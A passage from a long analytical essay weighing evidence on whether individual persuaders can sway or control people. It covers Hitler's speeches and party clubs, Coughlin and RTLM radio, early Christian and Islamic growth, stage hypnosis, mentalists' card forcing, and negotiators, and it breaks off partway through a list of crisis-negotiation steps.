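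Unemployment can't be the whole explanation. It was about the same at the July and November 1932 elections, yet the Nazis lost two million votes between them. Their best result came when Hitler was already chancellor and his followers were beating and jailing opponents. The Nazis also didn't simply win the votes of the jobless, since workers who had given up on the republic tended to turn to the Communists.

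### Did Hitler's speeches win votes?

If Hitler's speeches won votes, the Nazi vote share should have grown faster in places he visited than in similar places he didn't. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, looked for this pattern in about 1,000 counties and cities. They traced 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, and counted a place as visited if its centre lay within 10 kilometres of a speech.

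The party favoured populous places for Hitler's visits and, once he began campaigning by plane in 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed in each. If the Nazi share rose from 3% to 19% in the visited county and from 3% to 18% in the unvisited one, they would attribute one percentage point of the rise to the visit.

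Most of the estimated effects were within a point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Neither repeated visits nor bigger crowds increased the effect. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit was negative.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg, who did not campaign, limited campaigning to six days, during which Hitler flew to 21 meetings. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, these meetings won him one or two percentage points in the areas he visited. Selb and Munzert's figures suggest that those areas had about four million voters between them, so two points would be about 80,000 votes. Hitler lost the runoff, although he gained more than two million votes between the rounds.

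Comparing visited places with unvisited ones misses any effect Hitler had on the whole country at once. If Germans everywhere read about his speeches and warmed to him, the vote would rise equally in both groups and the estimate would be zero. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, because most of the press was local, the Nazis' own national newspaper sold few copies, and radio before 1933 was mostly hostile to the party. They are probably right about the speeches, but Hitler's reputation could still have spread in other ways, including through local party speakers, who had good reason to promote him.

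Hitler's 455 appearances drew a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Even if those were all different people and all of them voted Nazi, they would account for only about a quarter of the party's 17.3 million votes in March 1933, so most Nazi voters had probably never heard him speak in person.

Nazi marches seem to have been more effective than speeches. *Going Viral* (2025) used detailed records of voting and demonstrations in Hamburg and found that the marches raised average support for the party, although voters in some areas turned against it after seeing them. Even without a speech, a march shows bystanders that other people support the party, and it may also frighten them.

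### Choirs, gymnasts and rabbit breeders

Much of the Nazi Party's recruiting took place away from any speaker's platform. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs and associations in 229 German towns. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeding societies. They used a sample of party membership cards to measure how fast people in each town had joined the party.

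Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the Nazi Party in towns with more clubs than the median, and about 28 per 1,000 in towns with fewer. After adjusting for town size and the shares of Catholics and workers, a club density one standard deviation higher went with at least 15% faster entry into the party. Nazis might have founded some of the clubs, so Satyanath and colleagues also used the number of clubs each town had in the 1860s, decades before the party existed. That number predicted Nazi entry too.

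The likely reason is that people are more easily persuaded by someone they already know, which is also why Mormons had much more success converting their friends than missionaries had at the door. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to gymnastics clubs for 25 years when he joined the Nazi party in 1929, and he recruited many new members among people who already knew him. Another member had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he found out that a quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. The party's regional leader in Hanover called personal canvassing "the movement's most effective weapon."

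Clubs mattered most when the party was still small. They made no measurable difference in German states with stable governments, so a dense network of friends was not enough on its own. The study compares towns, and Hitler led the party in all of them, so it cannot rule out that he supplied the message that Wissner passed on.

### Hitler before the big rallies

Hitler's speeches may have mattered most before Selb and Munzert's data begin. In September 1919 he joined the German Workers' Party, one of many small nationalist groups in Munich. About 110 people came to hear his first advertised speech that October, and some 2,000 filled a beer hall for another in February 1920. By July 1921 the party relied on him so heavily for its audiences and income that when he resigned, he could demand sole control as a condition of returning.

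In his biography of Hitler, the historian Ian Kershaw accepts that Hitler's talent as a speaker was real and made him indispensable to the party. But he argues that Hitler would have remained a nobody without a lost war, a revolution and a widespread sense of humiliation. Hitler's early audiences were largely people who already hated the republic, so their response shows that he could excite sympathisers better than his rivals could.

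The most rapturous descriptions of Hitler's speeches come from people who became followers. Kurt Lüdecke, who later raised money for the Nazi party, likened hearing Hitler for the first time to a religious conversion. People who were unimpressed had less reason to write memoirs. Even Hitler's boast that he had no equal in swaying the masses comes from conversations that a former ally, Hermann Rauschning, later published, and historians dispute their authenticity. Selb and Munzert quote Kershaw's complaint that studies of Nazi propaganda have generally taken its success for granted.

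A speech can recruit activists as well as voters. Suppose a speech Hitler gave in 1922 won over one future organiser, who moved to another town and spent eight years building a branch there. The speech would have produced hundreds of votes in 1930 in a place Hitler had never visited, and a comparison of visited and unvisited counties would miss them. Selb and Munzert looked for faster growth in party organisation after his visits and found none over the years between elections, but their membership samples were too small to detect a brief rise in new members.

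The authorities who banned Hitler from speaking clearly thought he mattered. Attendance at party meetings fell markedly during the ban, and the party did badly in state elections. This is weak evidence that they were right, because the police were also watching the meetings more closely and the economy was recovering.

Individuals also mattered at the end. In August 1932 Hitler refused the vice-chancellorship and held out for the chancellorship, a gamble that a more cautious leader might not have taken. In January 1933, after his party had lost ground at the polls, Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, helped persuade Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. Papen believed that the conservatives in the cabinet would keep Hitler under control. The decisive persuasion therefore took place in a few conversations among a few men, with Papen doing much of the talking.

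Kershaw's *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987) concludes that Hitler really was popular once in power, far more so than his party. It draws on confidential reports by the regime's own officials and by its exiled opponents. Germans credited him with the economic recovery and a string of foreign successes won without a war. Propaganda built up this image, but the image depended on successes and faded as the war went badly. By then Hitler rarely spoke in public, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from defeat and how much from his silence.

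### One voice on the radio

Radio makes it easier to separate the effect of a message from what its audience already believed. Hills block signals regardless of local politics, so economists can compare places that received a broadcast with similar places that did not.

Maja Adena and colleagues studied how radio affected Nazi support in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015). While the Weimar Republic controlled the radio and broadcast news favourable to itself, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with radio reception. After Hitler became chancellor and his party took over the stations, the effect reversed within weeks. Later, antisemitic broadcasts had the most influence in places with a long history of antisemitism, and backfired in places with little.

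Father Charles Coughlin is better evidence for the power of a single person. He was a Catholic priest in Depression-era America with a famously warm voice and, at his height, about 30 million weekly listeners. He turned against President Franklin Roosevelt and later praised Nazism as a defence against communism. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) used differences in signal strength to estimate how his broadcasts affected the 1936 election. One standard deviation more exposure cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by about two percentage points, according to ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang*.

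In an interview, the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang puts Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with 11% for Fox News in an earlier study. A persuasion rate is the share of listeners who changed their behaviour, out of those who had not already been going to behave that way. In this case it is roughly

persuasion rate = fall in Roosevelt's vote ÷ (rise in listening × share who would otherwise have voted for him)

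Suppose a strong signal led an extra 10% of a county's voters to listen, and 70% of them would otherwise have backed Roosevelt. A two-point fall in his vote would then mean a persuasion rate of 2 ÷ (10 × 0.7), or about 29%. If the signal had led an extra 20% to listen, the same fall would mean a rate of only about 14%. The rate therefore depends heavily on estimates of how many people tuned in, which are much harder to make than estimates of signal strength.

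Even at 28%, Coughlin failed to convince nearly three in four of the listeners he might have turned, although they had chosen to listen to him. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The third-party candidate Coughlin supported won about 2% of the vote and, as Finn (2016) puts it in *Charles Coughlin*, failed spectacularly. Coughlin had more influence among Catholics and less in counties where more people could read. Wang also found that cities with better reception were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, but only after Coughlin's broadcasts had become openly antisemitic. That timing suggests that his words mattered, not just the habit of listening to him. We can't tell from these data how a less engaging priest would have done with the same script and stations.

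### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Hutu extremists seized control of Rwanda's government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the Tutsi's extermination. People often describe the station as a principal cause of the genocide, and an international tribunal convicted its founders.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate the effect of RTLM, a station that called for genocide. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12% to 13% higher where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation greater. A second station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so the content must have mattered, not just the presence of radio. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators,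 or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

Many of these people lived in villages that RTLM did not reach. By his estimates, the broadcasts added 6,000 militia members where people could hear the station and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages, probably because the first group recruited the second.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular view of RTLM in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. The station probably did not cover the whole country, and violence often began early in places it seems not to have reached. Most surviving inflammatory broadcasts date from mid-May or later, when most of the killing was over. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random from those who had confessed. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and none called it the most important reason. Most had joined after someone came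 to them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. Straus concludes that radio had real but "marginal and conditional" effects, and he repeats this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2019).

The two accounts are closer than they look. In Straus's survey, 15% said that radio had led them to take part, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 10% of participation to it. A man whose neighbour heard RTLM and then fetched him would truthfully tell Straus that radio had not persuaded him, but Yanagizawa-Drott would count his participation as an effect of the station. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* argues that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's can't disprove Straus's main argument, that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way.

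Neither account depends much on a gifted speaker. RTLM told its listeners that the government wanted Tutsi killed and would not punish the killers. This information about who held power would have frightened or encouraged listeners whoever delivered it. The station was responsible for a tenth of the participation in the genocide, which is an appalling effect, but the rest happened without it.

### How a thousand believers become millions

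Founders of religions were not demagogues, but Scott Alexander's ladder of persuaders puts them on the same scale as Hitler, and higher up. Many of them have far more followers today than they ever met. The sociologist Rodney Stark, who studied the Mormon records, showed in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) how little persuasion per person this requires. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% per decade, close to the rate at which the Mormons had grown:

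Christians in a given year = 1,000 × 1.4^(decades since the year 40)

| Year | Christians |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 218,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million |
| 350 | 33.9 million |

The last figure is more than half the population of the Roman Empire, which Stark put at 60 million. Growth of 40% per decade is about 3.4% a year. At that rate, each Christian had to add one believer every thirty years on average, counting children, beyond those needed to replace members who died or left. This growth did not require mass conversions or brilliant preachers, though both may have existed.

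Stark's starting number is a guess, and he chose a growth rate that would connect it to historians' estimates for the fourth century. The result is very sensitive to that rate. At 30% per decade there would have been 3.4 million Christians in 350, and at 50% there would have been 288 million, nearly five times the population of the empire. The calculation shows that slow growth could have been enough, but it does not show whether growth was steady.

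Christianity's growth is also very weak evidence of how persuasive its founder was. If Jesus and his first disciples had left 10,000 followers instead of 1,000, Christianity would have reached each later size only about 68 years sooner at the same growth rate. What his followers did over the next three centuries mattered much more. Stark stresses that Christians made converts among friends and relatives, had more children than their neighbours and nursed each other through epidemics. A founder can influence all of these through what he teaches, and a teaching that ordinary people spread for centuries is a remarkable achievement, but a different one from being irresistible in conversation.

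Islam gained its early followers through several processes, which a count of followers doesn't distinguish. Muhammad preached in Mecca for about twelve years, against growing persecution, and probably won no more than a few hundred followers. Muslims hold that the Quran he recited is the word of God, and many would attribute its effect on listeners to that rather than to his skill. In 622 he moved to Medina, where people from two feuding tribes had accepted his message and promised to protect him. They also needed an arbitrator both sides could trust, and he proved a very capable one.

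Over the next ten years Muhammad made treaties and alliances, fought several battles with the Meccans and agreed a truce with them. In 630 he entered Mecca with a large army and little bloodshed, and pardoned most of his former enemies. Many Arabian tribes then sent delegations to make terms. Some joined out of conviction and others to ally with the strongest power in Arabia. Several broke away when he died in 632.

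After Muhammad's death, his successors conquered Syria, Egypt and Persia. The conquests brought millions of people under Muslim rule without converting most of them. The historian Richard Bulliet used family trees in medieval biographical dictionaries to estimate that it took until the ninth century, nearly two hundred years after the conquest, for half of Iran's population to become Muslim. In Indonesia, which the Arab armies never reached, traders and teachers did much to spread Islam centuries later. Muhammad's career is strong evidence of exceptional ability as a preacher, judge, diplomat and commander, but it doesn't measure how many people he could have convinced by talking to them.

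### The right person at the right time

Historians often explain a leader like Hitler as the right person at the right time. This can sound like a refusal to choose, but it makes a definite claim, which is that talent and circumstances multiply each other's effects. Suppose that two agitators, one gifted and one ordinary, would win these shares of the vote:

| | Prosperous year | Depression |
|---|---|---|
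| Ordinary agitator | 1% | 10% |
| Gifted agitator | 3% | 37% |

These numbers are invented, though they resemble the Nazi results of 1928 and July 1932. Removing the depression reduces the party's vote by 34 points, and replacing the gifted agitator with an ordinary one reduces it by 27. The losses add up to 61 points, more than the party's total of 37, because the result required both the man and the times. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the result belongs to each.

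The historical record can't fully separate Hitler's talent from the conditions in which he ran. Erich Ludendorff, a general then far better known than Hitler, ran for president in 1925 with Nazi support and won about 1% of the vote. He might have done much better in 1932. If an ordinary nationalist could have won 30% that year, Hitler's talent accounted for only seven points of his 37%, but nobody can rerun the election without him to find out.

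Oswald Mosley, whom contemporaries ranked among the best speakers in Britain, founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932, during the Depression, but it never won a seat in Parliament. Britain had not lost a war or seen hyperinflation wipe out its savings, and its government was stable. In Germany, too, dense networks of clubs did not help the Nazis where government was stable.

Alexander points out that there has been only one Hitler, but a crisis like Germany's has also happened only about once. Germany was a large industrial country with weak institutions, and within fifteen years it went through a defeat, a revolution, a hyperinflation and then a depression. Hitler was extraordinary if only one such country in a hundred has an equally gifted agitator ready at the time. But if nearly all of them do, the world will see a Hitler about as often as it sees a crisis like Germany's.

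## Do stage hypnotists and mentalists control minds?

Unlike a demagogue, a stage hypnotist seems to take control of another person within an hour and without the help of an economic crisis. Volunteers forget their own names, drive imaginary Ferraris and weep over imaginary dogs they think they have run over. Some say afterwards that they would have done anything the hypnotist told them to. Mentalists, who perform tricks that look like mind-reading or mind control, seem to do much the same without hypnosis.

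### How a show finds its performers

Stroud's *Beyond Svengali* (2013) describes the usual order of a stage hypnosis show, based on twelve shows she attended and on hypnotists' manuals. The hypnotist talks to the audience about hypnosis, reassures them and invites people on stage. Anyone who dreads performing stays seated. Many hypnotists also test the whole audience. Nautilus' *Are You Hypnotizable?* (2024) describes a show for about 200 new university students, who were told to clasp their hands and imagine a thread winding around them. The hypnotist called up the students who couldn't pull their hands apart.

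On stage, the hypnotist performs an induction, a short procedure that usually involves relaxation and is meant to bring on hypnosis. Volunteers who respond weakly go back to their seats before the comic routines begin.

Psychologists measure suggestibility, or how readily a person responds to suggestions, with simple tasks. On the Harvard scale, people listen to a recorded induction and then to 12 suggestions, such as that one arm is too stiff to bend or that a fly is buzzing around them. They score a point for each suggestion they respond to. On the similar Stanford scale, about 15% of people score high, 15% score low and 70% fall in between, according to *No Association Between Hypnotizability and Basal Ganglia Morphometry* (2026).

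These shares depend heavily on whom researchers test. *HGSHS-5:G* (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies, mostly of students, that used the full Harvard scale. Of 1,963 people, 31% scored high and 12% scored low, and the share of high scorers ranged from 17% to 48% across the studies. Four other studies gave a five-task version to surgical patients and other laypeople. About one in six of them scored high and more than a third responded to none of the tasks, though part of that gap may come from the shorter test.

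People who score high on hypnotizability also aren't necessarily under the hypnotist's control. On another scale, psychology students at the University of Sussex needed only 5.35 points out of 10 to rank in the top 15%, according to *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*.

Suppose 500 people come to a show, with high, medium and low scorers in the Stanford proportions. The hypnotist tries the hand test, which works on 90% of the high scorers, 50% of the medium and 10% of the low. One in five of the people whose hands lock is willing to go on stage, and the hypnotist keeps the best twelve.

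| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the audience | 75 | 350 | 75 | 500 |
| Hands stay locked | 68 | 175 | 7 | 250 |
| Go on stage | 14 | 35 | 1 | 50 |
| Stay for the show | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The pass rates are invented, but half the room could realistically end up with locked hands. Stroud cites experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which about half of the students couldn't unclasp their hands after a researcher told them they couldn't, with no hypnotic induction. About a quarter couldn't remember their own names.

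The hypnotist in the example ends up with twelve strong responders, 2.4% of the audience. The other 488 people see everyone on stage obey, much as a visitor to Persuader A's meetings would see half the room convert.

Real hypnotists probably can't choose this well. Heap (2025), in *Hypnosis on the Stage*, says that reliably finding highly suggestible people takes a lengthy laboratory procedure. Heap, a psychologist who has given expert evidence in lawsuits over stage hypnosis, also reports that Crawford and colleagues tested the participants in a stage show in 1992 and found them only slightly more suggestible than average.

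People who respond fairly ordinarily to hypnosis can still put on a remarkable show, because the audience expects one. In *Stage Hypnosis and Will*, Heap (2026) compares stage volunteers with laboratory participants. When a hypnotist suggests that they are sleepy, laboratory participants hardly change outwardly, whereas stage volunteers slump over each other and slide to the floor. When the hypnotist suggests that they are children again, stage volunteers giggle, fight and run about. Laboratory participants, who have no paying audience, may describe experiences just as vivid.

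Some hypnotists have dropped the induction. At a show Heap attended, the hypnotist Martin Taylor insisted that nobody was under hypnosis, and the volunteers behaved as they do at any other show. Some volunteers fake it, and the manuals Stroud read say that fakers often make excellent performers. Suggestion also can't give volunteers a skill they lack. One hypnotist got a whole group to imitate his Southern accent, but when he told one man that he could speak an alien language, the man tried a few syllables and gave up.

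### The snake and the acid

Two American experiments, published in 1939 and 1952, seemed to show that hypnosis could make people do dangerous things, not only the silly things they do on stage. Hypnotised people tried to pick up dangerous snakes and threw acid at an assistant, while people who weren't hypnotised were unwilling to.

Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated the procedure at the University of Sydney with better controls. They asked each participant to pick up a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and to throw the acid in an assistant's face. They had silently lowered an invisible sheet of glass in front of the snake. They washed the participant's hand straight after it touched the acid, and secretly swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before asking anyone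 to throw it.

Six participants were deeply hypnotised. Another six had never responded to hypnosis, and Evans told them to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotised. Orne, who instructed both groups, didn't know who was pretending, so he couldn't put more pressure on one group than on the other.

| Six people in each group | What they did |
|---|---|
| Hypnotised | Five attempted everything. A harmless lizard upset the sixth, who went no further. |
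| Pretending to be hypnotised | All six attempted everything. |
| Awake, with an experimenter who took compliance for granted | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused to touch the snake. |
| Awake, with an experimenter who hinted that they would refuse | Three tried to pick up the snake, and one attempted the acid tasks. |

Orne and Evans also informally asked some fellow academics to do the same things. All of them refused even to take out the coin, and attempts to persuade them failed.

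Nearly all the participants who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. They assumed that someone had removed the snake's venom, or that the assistant would duck. They were right that the researchers would protect them, so their behaviour is evidence of how much people will do when they trust the setting, not that anybody can talk them into risking their lives. The rehearsals at Jonestown gave Jim Jones's followers a similar reason to think a cup of poison was harmless, though their trust was misplaced.

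With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of hypnosis. The hypnotised participants also said they felt more passive and less worried about the consequences than when Orne and Evans made the same requests the next day, while they were awake. But people who didn't feel this way did the same things. In later experiments, hypnotised people committed theft and cut up the national flag, and Heap reports in *Hypnosis and Will* (2025) that people pretending to be hypnotised were again just as obedient. He concludes that there is no convincing evidence that hypnotised people obey more than others under the same pressure.

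### Are hypnotic experiences real?

Hypnotised people may not be pretending, even if they obey no more than people who are. Ernest Hilgard, a Stanford psychologist who helped devise the Stanford scales, thought hypnosis was a special state in which the mind divides, so that one part carries out a suggestion without the rest being aware of it. He suggested to hypnotised people that a hand in icy water would not hurt. They reported little pain, but when he asked to hear from a "hidden observer" inside them, some reported much more.

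The psychologists Theodore Barber and Nicholas Spanos thought that motivation, imagination and expectation could explain hypnosis without any special state. When Barber urged people to try hard and imagine vividly, they responded about as much as people did after a hypnotic induction. Spanos found that the hidden observer reported more or less pain depending on what he had led people to expect, which badly weakened Hilgard's best-known evidence.

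In Cosmic Pancakes' *JOHN F KIHLSTROM INTERVIEW (PART 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom objects that with enough encouragement, people may go through the motions without having the experience. Behaviour that anyone can imitate therefore can't settle the argument.

Researchers have since looked for responses that are hard to fake. *The Existence of a Hypnotic State Revealed by Eye Movements* describes a woman who enters hypnosis when she hears a single word. Her automatic eye movements then change in ways that people simulating hypnosis couldn't copy. She has the highest possible score on both the Harvard and the Stanford scales, but *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors* notes that people like her are very rare. *Hypnotic induction is followed by state-like changes in the organization of EEG* found that patterns of brain activity changed in highly suggestible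 people after an induction, but it compared only 12 of them with 11 unresponsive people.

These results make it hard to believe that all hypnosis is play-acting, though they don't show that most volunteers enter a special state. Heap thinks trance explains little, but even he accepts in *Back in the room* (2015) that stage volunteers are telling the truth when they say they felt under the hypnotist's control. Terhune et al. (2016) describe the main feature of a response to hypnotic suggestion as the feeling of not being the author of one's own actions.

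But feeling a loss of control does not mean a person will obey any command the hypnotist gives. A responsive person given the suggestion "Your arm is getting lighter" feels the arm rise by itself, but Heap expects a hypnotised person told "Lift your arm" to experience it as an order. Someone could have vivid hallucinations on stage and still refuse an order to hand over a bank card.

### What mentalists really do

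Derren Brown, a British performer, is the best-known living mentalist. Ferriss (2024) introduces him in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* as someone who can "predict, suggest, and even control human behavior". Brown rejects the paranormal. According to Lamont (2009) in *Mesmerists, mediums and mind-readers*, he has instead suggested that he relies on reading body language and on neurolinguistic programming, a self-help method that proponents say can influence people through patterns of speech.

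Such an explanation can be part of the trick. In *Fake science*, an amateur magician identified which of a lecturer's hands held a coin, four times out of four, in front of psychology students. He falsely told them he was using suggestion and reading tiny facial expressions. Afterwards the students believed more strongly that people can do such things, and it made no difference whether the researchers had introduced him as a magician or as a psychologist. People who cite mentalists as proof of mind control may have got the idea from a performer's false explanation.

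Brown has exposed some of his own methods. In *The System* (2008), he divided 7,776 people into six groups and gave each group a different horse in a six-horse race. Only the group with the winning horse received another tip, and he divided that group the same way for the next race. The numbers fell to 1,296, 216, 36, 6 and finally 1. The last person, a woman, had received the winner before each of five races in a row, so she had every reason to believe that he could predict the future. Anyone could use this procedure to produce one such believer every time, without any gift for persuasion.

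In the same programme, viewers saw Brown toss a coin and get ten heads in a row. He later revealed that he had filmed himself for hours until it happened. With a fair coin, a run of ten heads takes 2,046 tosses on average. Television editing can make almost any rare success look like a power, because viewers never see the failures.

In Brown's *The Push* (2016), actors led four people, one at a time, through a series of requests that began with passing off meat snacks as vegetarian and ended with pushing a man off a roof. Three of the four pushed him, not knowing that he was safe. Brown had screened applicants in a room where actors stood up whenever a bell rang, and he chose from those who copied the actors. By the end, the participants also feared going to prison if they didn't push. Screening, social proof and threats therefore all contributed, and viewers can judge how much each participant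 believed only from the edited programme.

### Forcing a card

Mentalists have some influence over what people choose, and researchers have measured it. Magicians use the term "forcing" for steering a spectator towards a particular choice without the spectator noticing.

In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a magician approached people on campuses and in the streets of Vancouver. He flicked through a deck in about half a second, letting one card show for longer than the rest, and asked each person to pick a card by looking at it. Of 105 people, 103 picked the card he wanted, and about nine in ten of those felt they had chosen freely. Some invented reasons for their choice, and several said the card's bright colour had attracted them, even when the card was black.

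The target was probably the only card anyone could see clearly, which would explain the 98% success rate without mind control. When Olson and colleagues showed 26 cards in quick succession on a computer, with one on screen about three times as long as the others, people chose that card on 30% of trials, about eight times as often as they would at random. The live magician may have done better because of social pressure, since several participants said they had felt nervous, or because he timed the cards better.

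Tricks that rely on words and gestures are a closer test of persuasion. In one of Brown's, the performer tries to make people think of the three of diamonds by drawing a small 3 in the air and saying "boom, boom, boom" while asking them to imagine the middle of a card. Pailhès and Kuhn tested the trick live and on video in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*. Medical Xpress' *Psychologists show that embedding primes in a person's speech can influence people's* (2020) reports that 17.8% of people chose the three of diamonds, compared with the 1.9% expected from random choice, though people don't choose cards at random. Many of those who picked it felt free and in control. The hints work surprisingly well, but they failed with more than four in five people, so a performer needs a backup for when they fail.

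Some of these methods are also fragile. When a magician lays four cards in a row, people tend to take the third from their left, which is easy to reach and not at the edge. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, 52% did so, close to magicians' average estimate of 57%. Pailhès found that a small change in wording could weaken the effect. In her talk *Secrets of the mind and free will revealed by magic tricks* (Amara), she explains that the share taking the most reachable card fell from 60% to 35% when she told people to choose a card and then push it, instead of just telling them to push one.

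Other tricks don't influence the choice at all. A magician puts two cards on the table, asks a spectator to touch one, and decides what her choice means after she has made it. If she touches the card he wants her to have, he tells her to keep it. If she touches the other, he takes it away and leaves her with the one he wanted.

### People who don't want to comply

Nobody has demonstrated that a hypnotist or a mentalist can control an unwilling person. Mentalists can get people to pick a particular card, but hardly anyone cares which card they pick, so this is poor evidence that someone could force a decision that matters. Hypnotists can have much stronger effects on a suggestible minority, but the people on stage have volunteered.

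Orne and Evans doubted that a laboratory experiment could ever settle whether hypnosis can make people commit antisocial acts, because participants assume that researchers won't let them do real harm. An experiment could remove this assumption only by putting somebody in real danger or convincing participants that it had done so.

Outside the laboratory, some defendants claim that hypnosis made them commit a crime, and some patients report that a hypnotist assaulted them while they were unable to resist. We can't isolate the effect of hypnosis from these cases, because a defendant has a reason to blame the hypnotist, and fear or shock can also leave a patient unable to resist.

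## What do skilled negotiators do that others do not?

Negotiators regularly reach agreement with people who start out opposed to them. Unlike a hypnotist, they can offer something in return, and a trade can change what people do without changing what they believe or want. For example, a shopkeeper may agree to pay a supplier more only because there is nowhere else to buy.

Each side's power depends largely on its outside option, meaning what it could do without a deal. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, used the example of a used Toyota. The seller could trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they have $4,000 to divide, which negotiation researchers call the pie. The price is

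price = seller's outside option + seller's share of the pie × (buyer's outside option − seller's outside option)

The seller could either learn to talk better and get 60% of the surplus instead of 50%, or call another dealer who offers $20,000 for the car.

| | Seller can get $18,000 elsewhere | Seller can get $20,000 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Seller wins 50% of the pie | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Seller wins 60% of the pie | $20,400 | $21,200 |

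Better talk adds $400 to the price, while the phone call adds $1,000. To get $21,000 by talk alone, the seller would have to win 75% of the pie. A buyer who knows about the dealer's $22,000 car has no reason to pay more than that unless the seller persuades them, truthfully or not, that the seller's car is better.

Preparation can make up for some lack of power. In an experiment reported in *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power*, the stronger side normally outscored the weaker by about eight points. The gap disappeared when the weaker side set a goal or planned how to reach one. The experiment had only about 20 pairs in each group, so it provides only a rough estimate of the size of this benefit.

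### How much negotiators differ

Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues had nearly 150 MBA students each negotiate with several classmates in turn, a design called a round robin. Individual differences accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores, according to the Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*

Suppose the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds fell within 10 points of the average. If the 46% of variance is all due to differences in ability, someone better than about five-sixths of the class would score roughly 7 points above average over many negotiations. That is a sizeable advantage, but a share of variance doesn't measure how much money the advantage is worth. If all the students struck similar deals, even the best would have gained little.

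A later study by Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, suggests that much depends on who negotiates with whom. Two people can't repeat a negotiation without the first one affecting the second, so the researchers used twins as stand-ins for each other. While two people negotiated, their twins negotiated the same deal elsewhere. The particular pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. This fits a commenter's suggestion on *The Three AI Pills* that different people are susceptible to different persuaders.

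Researchers have had more trouble working out which traits make a good negotiator. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein combined the available studies and found that personality and intelligence both predicted results, though for decades most researchers had thought they mattered little. Intelligence seems to help mainly when a deal covers several issues and each side can give up what it cares less about. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that more intelligent students in the round robin created more value but claimed slightly less of it, so they did not end up significantly better off. Students with a positive attitude and high expectations did better, though some may have expected to do well because they already knew they were good at negotiating.

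### Watching good negotiators at work

For *The Effective Negotiator* (1978), Neil Rackham and John Carlisle studied negotiators' behavior rather than their traits. They observed 48 skilled negotiators in 102 sessions and compared them with a group of average negotiators. Both sides had rated the skilled negotiators, who also had a record of success and of agreements that held up afterwards, as effective.

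| | Effective | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, as a share of what they said | 21.3% | 9.6% |
| Irritating phrases, such as "generous offer", per hour | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Immediate counter-proposals per hour | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Reasons given to support each argument | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Options considered per issue when planning | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Skilled negotiators give fewer reasons, because an opponent can ignore two strong reasons and attack a weak third. They also ask more questions, which reveal what the other side wants and give the negotiator time to think.

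The comparison can't show that these habits caused the success, though they sound sensible. Someone who bargains for a company with many alternative suppliers will build up a good record and can be patient and polite with little risk. Asking opponents for ratings also favours pleasant people, whether or not they get better terms. To test the habits, researchers would have to teach them to a random half of a group and give everyone the same deals to negotiate.

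### Negotiating with armed police outside

Crisis negotiators talk to people who have taken hostages, barricaded themselves in or threatened to kill themselves. Before the talking starts, police surround the scene, block escape and keep others away. Negotiators then stall, because strong emotions tend to fade and people get tired and hungry. According to a police guide that UpCounsel reprints, Seattle's negotiators spent 407 staff hours on 32 incidents in 1994, or almost 13 per incident.

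The best-known model of the conversation is the FBI's Behavioral Change Stairway, which Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, describe as five steps:

1. **Active listening.** The negotiator asks open questions, repeats back what the person has said and names the emotions behind it.
2. **Empathy.** The negotiator comes to understand the person's situation and feelings, and makes this understanding clear.
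3. **Rapport.** The person begins to trust the negotiator.
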